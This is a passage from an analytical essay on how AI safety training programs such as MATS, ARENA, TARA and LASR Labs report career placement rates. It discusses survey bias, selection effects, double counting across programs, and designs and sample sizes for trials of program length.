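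| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 90% | Not given | Not given | Having "gone on to work" in AI safety or security |
| TARA | 14 weeks, part-time | 60% | 9 of 15 | One year | A fellowship or an AI safety role |
| ARENA, eighth round | 5 weeks | 23% | 6 of 26 | Last day of the course | A confirmed full-time AI safety job starting within four months |

Someone who worked in AI safety for six months and then left would count as a success for LASR Labs but not for MATS. LASR Labs also mentions alumni who do AI safety research in PhD programs, and it may count them in its 90% figure.

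MATS has had 446 fellows but does not say how many of them the 80% figure covers. In the call for its ninth cohort, MATS limited the claim to people who had graduated before 2025, which gave everyone counted time to look for work. MATS dropped this condition in the later call.

An older survey has better documentation. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs what they were doing, and 72 people (46%) answered. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, but that includes 29% who were doing research independently, without necessarily having an employer. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in total, 85 of whom did not answer. The true share could therefore lie anywhere between these limits:

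if none of the others worked in the field: 56 ÷ 157 = 36%

if all of them did: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90%

People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer, so the true share may well be below 78%. A newer MATS survey, conducted in 2025 with 123 respondents, has the same problem. MATS advises treating its results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to take part.

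The definition of success matters as much as the response rate. About five months after the 2024 extension, 61% of the fellows MATS surveyed were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. MATS could accurately have reported a success rate of either 61% or 83%, depending on whether it counted the related work.

TARA's 2025 cohort had 19 graduates, so its figure of 9 out of 15 leaves out four. Depending on what happened to them, the rate for all graduates is between 47% (9 of 19) and 68% (13 of 19). Even setting those four aside, the sample is so small that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. TARA also counts a place on another fellowship as a success, while ARENA counts only jobs.

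ARENA's 23% is the lowest rate and the least informative about the course, because the six people it counts all had their offers before they arrived. Another six were in hiring processes on the last day, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA's office. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", meaning they would not have happened without the course, although neither person had a job yet. Eight others were applying for jobs and five planned to. A survey a year later might find a much higher rate.

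Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, examined 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none published a comparison group. After reading the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment with a response rate and said it aimed to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### How two equally effective programs can report different rates

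Full-time fellowships tend to admit people who already have good prospects. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at about 5% for MATS and 20% for SPAR. It estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or the equivalent. Many such people would find a job in the field without the fellowship.

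An example with invented numbers shows how this affects placement rates. Within a year, 80% of experienced researchers and 30% of newcomers would find an AI safety job without any program. A full-time fellowship and a part-time course each take 100 people, and each gets ten people a job they would not otherwise have found:

| | Fellowship | Part-time course |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | 80 | 20 |
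| Newcomers | 20 | 80 |
| Would have found a job anyway | 64 + 6 = 70 | 16 + 24 = 40 |
| Found a job because of the program | 10 | 10 |
| Reported placement rate | 80% | 50% |

The fellowship reports a rate 30 percentage points higher, although the two programs have the same effect. If the fellowship had no effect, it would still report 70%. If the fellowship took 520 hours, like LASR Labs, and the course took 112, like TARA's Saturdays, the course would achieve 4.6 times as much per hour of participants' time.

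Longer programs are not always more selective. ARENA is far more selective than TARA, though TARA lasts nearly three times as long. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth round, 12 had a PhD or were working on one. Anyone comparing the two programs' career outcomes would need to know what similar people achieved without either program.

In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so alumni's career outcomes may reflect whom MATS selects more than what it does for them. The argument is plausible, but willingness to attend unpaid shows commitment rather than an ability to get hired.

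A fellow getting a job also doesn't always add a researcher to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the program has only changed who got the job. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

### Attending several programs in turn

The *Roadmap* describes a typical route with four levels:

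1. An introductory course, such as the five- or six-day courses from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online.
2. Technical training, at ARENA or through its online material.
3. One or more part-time research programs, such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, ideally leading to a first paper.
4. A full-time fellowship, such as MATS.

The *Roadmap* estimates that moving into full-time AI safety work takes several months if all goes well and a year or more in the median case. A program for people early in that transition will therefore look worse than one for people near the end of it if both check on their alumni after six months.

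Not everyone follows this order. Some people come to ARENA after a fellowship, and the *Roadmap* advises people who already have engineering skills and several publications to apply directly to the top fellowships or for jobs.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 (21%) had attended at least one other fellowship. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The real numbers may be higher, since some people leave short courses off their profiles. Clay also estimated, quickly and without a formal definition, that 80% of all the alumni worked in AI safety, about the same share as at MATS.

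If someone attends TARA, then ARENA, then MATS and finds a job, all three programs can count that job. Adding up the programs' placements would count one new researcher three times. Crediting only MATS because it came last would be just as wrong, since the person might not have been admitted without the earlier courses.

The value of a given number of weeks depends on what a person has already done. Two weeks on transformers may be what a newcomer needs to qualify for a research program, but a former MATS fellow would learn much less from them. The value also depends on what comes next. If a bootcamp raises someone's chance of getting into a fellowship from 10% to 15%, and the fellowship raises their chance of a job from 40% to 80%, the bootcamp adds only two percentage points to their chance of a job:

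(0.15 − 0.10) × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.02

The bootcamp has made its graduates 1.5 times as likely to be admitted to the fellowship, but a survey of jobs would barely show the difference. Fellowship places are also limited, so one graduate's admission may mean that another applicant is rejected.

### Learning or a line on a resume

Part of a program's effect on careers comes from the credential. In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents said MATS had helped them by improving their skills, and 30 said it had strengthened their resume. Extra weeks may not make a credential more valuable, because employers may care mainly that a selective program admitted the person. A short, selective program could therefore place more people in jobs than a longer one that teaches more.

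ARENA tried to find out how much attendance matters by comparing what happened to borderline applicants who did and did not get a place. Hindmarch, ARENA's program lead, mentioned this unpublished comparison in the debate about signaling. Attending seemed to have an effect for these applicants, though he accepted that the credential could explain it.

Hindmarch did not say how many people the comparison covered or what outcome it used. Even a large effect would show only that attending ARENA is better than not attending, not whether participants needed all five weeks.

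### Comparing people just above and below the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a more formal version of the same idea, called a regression discontinuity design. Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff should be similar, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due to the program. She suggests checking whether applicants work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which researchers can often see from public profiles.

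MATS has much of the necessary data. For summer 2026, it scored about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). In earlier cohorts, written applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so applicants just below the cutoff were probably not much weaker than those just above it.

Two things complicate this comparison. Mentors rank the finalists for their own projects, so MATS has many small admission cutoffs rather than one. Rejected applicants also often try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If a quarter of the comparison group later got in, a true effect of ten percentage points would look like seven and a half.

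One commenter on the audit, who has worked with ML4Good, objected that comparing borderline applicants misses the people who matter most. In their experience, the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without a program. Both could be right, because a program might help such people enter the field a year earlier even if they would have entered it anyway.

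The bigger problem for studying length is that this design compares a whole program with no program. Researchers could estimate the effects of a five-week course and a thirteen-week fellowship separately, but the difference between the two estimates would also reflect the programs' teaching, mentors and applicants.

### Comparing cohorts before and after a change

A program that changes its length while keeping its name and staff allows a more direct comparison. MATS runs for ten weeks in autumn 2026, after a twelve-week program in the summer, so researchers could compare the two cohorts' careers 18 months after each finishes.

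However, other things also change between cohorts: students are freer in summer than in autumn, the job market shifts, and AI tools improve. If MATS always runs the short program in autumn, even many years of data could not separate the effect of the two weeks from that of the season. MATS could solve this by running the short program at a different time each year. Comparing MATS with a program whose length stayed the same would help account for changes in the job market.

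Extensions would still make the result harder to interpret, because most fellows in both cohorts would stay on for much longer than the two-week difference in program length.

### Assigning the length at random

The most reliable design is to admit people first and then randomly assign them to the shorter or longer version. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) describes such a trial, which randomly assigned American high-school students to six weeks at a university, one week there, six months of mostly online activities, or a control group. The researchers followed the students until they graduated from college, according to NBER's *STEM Summer Programs and Students’ Educational Outcomes*. The trial covered three summers, and the one-week program typically takes 75 to 120 students a year, according to J-PAL, a research center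 that specializes in randomized trials. Such a trial can therefore work with groups about the size of a MATS cohort.

Ryan Kidd of MATS has objected to choosing fellows by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to select the people they work with, and he thinks AI is advancing too fast to risk admitting weaker fellows. Using a lottery only to assign admitted fellows to a shorter or longer program would avoid much of this problem, because mentors would still choose every fellow. Both groups would also have the same credential, as long as employers don't care which version someone attended.

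ARENA could test the effect of program length by asking admitted applicants with five weeks free to agree to be placed in either the full course or a two-week version. The result would apply only to people who could attend either one. Someone who can get only two weeks off work may have to choose between a short course and no course.

### How many participants a trial would need

The number depends on how large a difference the trial should be able to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two placement rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

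n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 60% of people find a job after the shorter version and 70% after the longer one, each group needs 353 people:

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 = 353

The table applies the formula to three differences, with 27 people in each ARENA cohort and 120 in each MATS cohort:

| Placement rates | Participants in total | ARENA cohorts | MATS cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
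| 60% and 80% | 158 | 6 | 2 |
| 60% and 70% | 706 | 27 | 6 |
| 60% and 65% | 2,934 | 109 | 25 |

At three cohorts a year, ARENA would need nine years to detect a difference of ten percentage points and MATS would need two, plus time to follow up the last cohort. Three extra weeks of teaching probably make a smaller difference, since a whole program might add only ten points. Detecting a five-point difference would take ARENA 36 years. A smaller trial that found no significant difference would not show that the two lengths work equally well.

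Programs could pool their participants, as Thomas-Walters recommends for studies of borderline applicants, but they would have to agree on two program lengths and one definition of success.

A test of skills would need far fewer people than a survey of jobs, because it measures how well each person does rather than only whether they succeeded. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, each group needs about 63 people (2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.5²), or 126 in total. ARENA could reach that number with five cohorts, in less than two years. Participants could take the test six months after the course, with markers who did not know which version each person had attended. The trial could then show how much more people remember from five weeks than from two, without the credential affecting the result.
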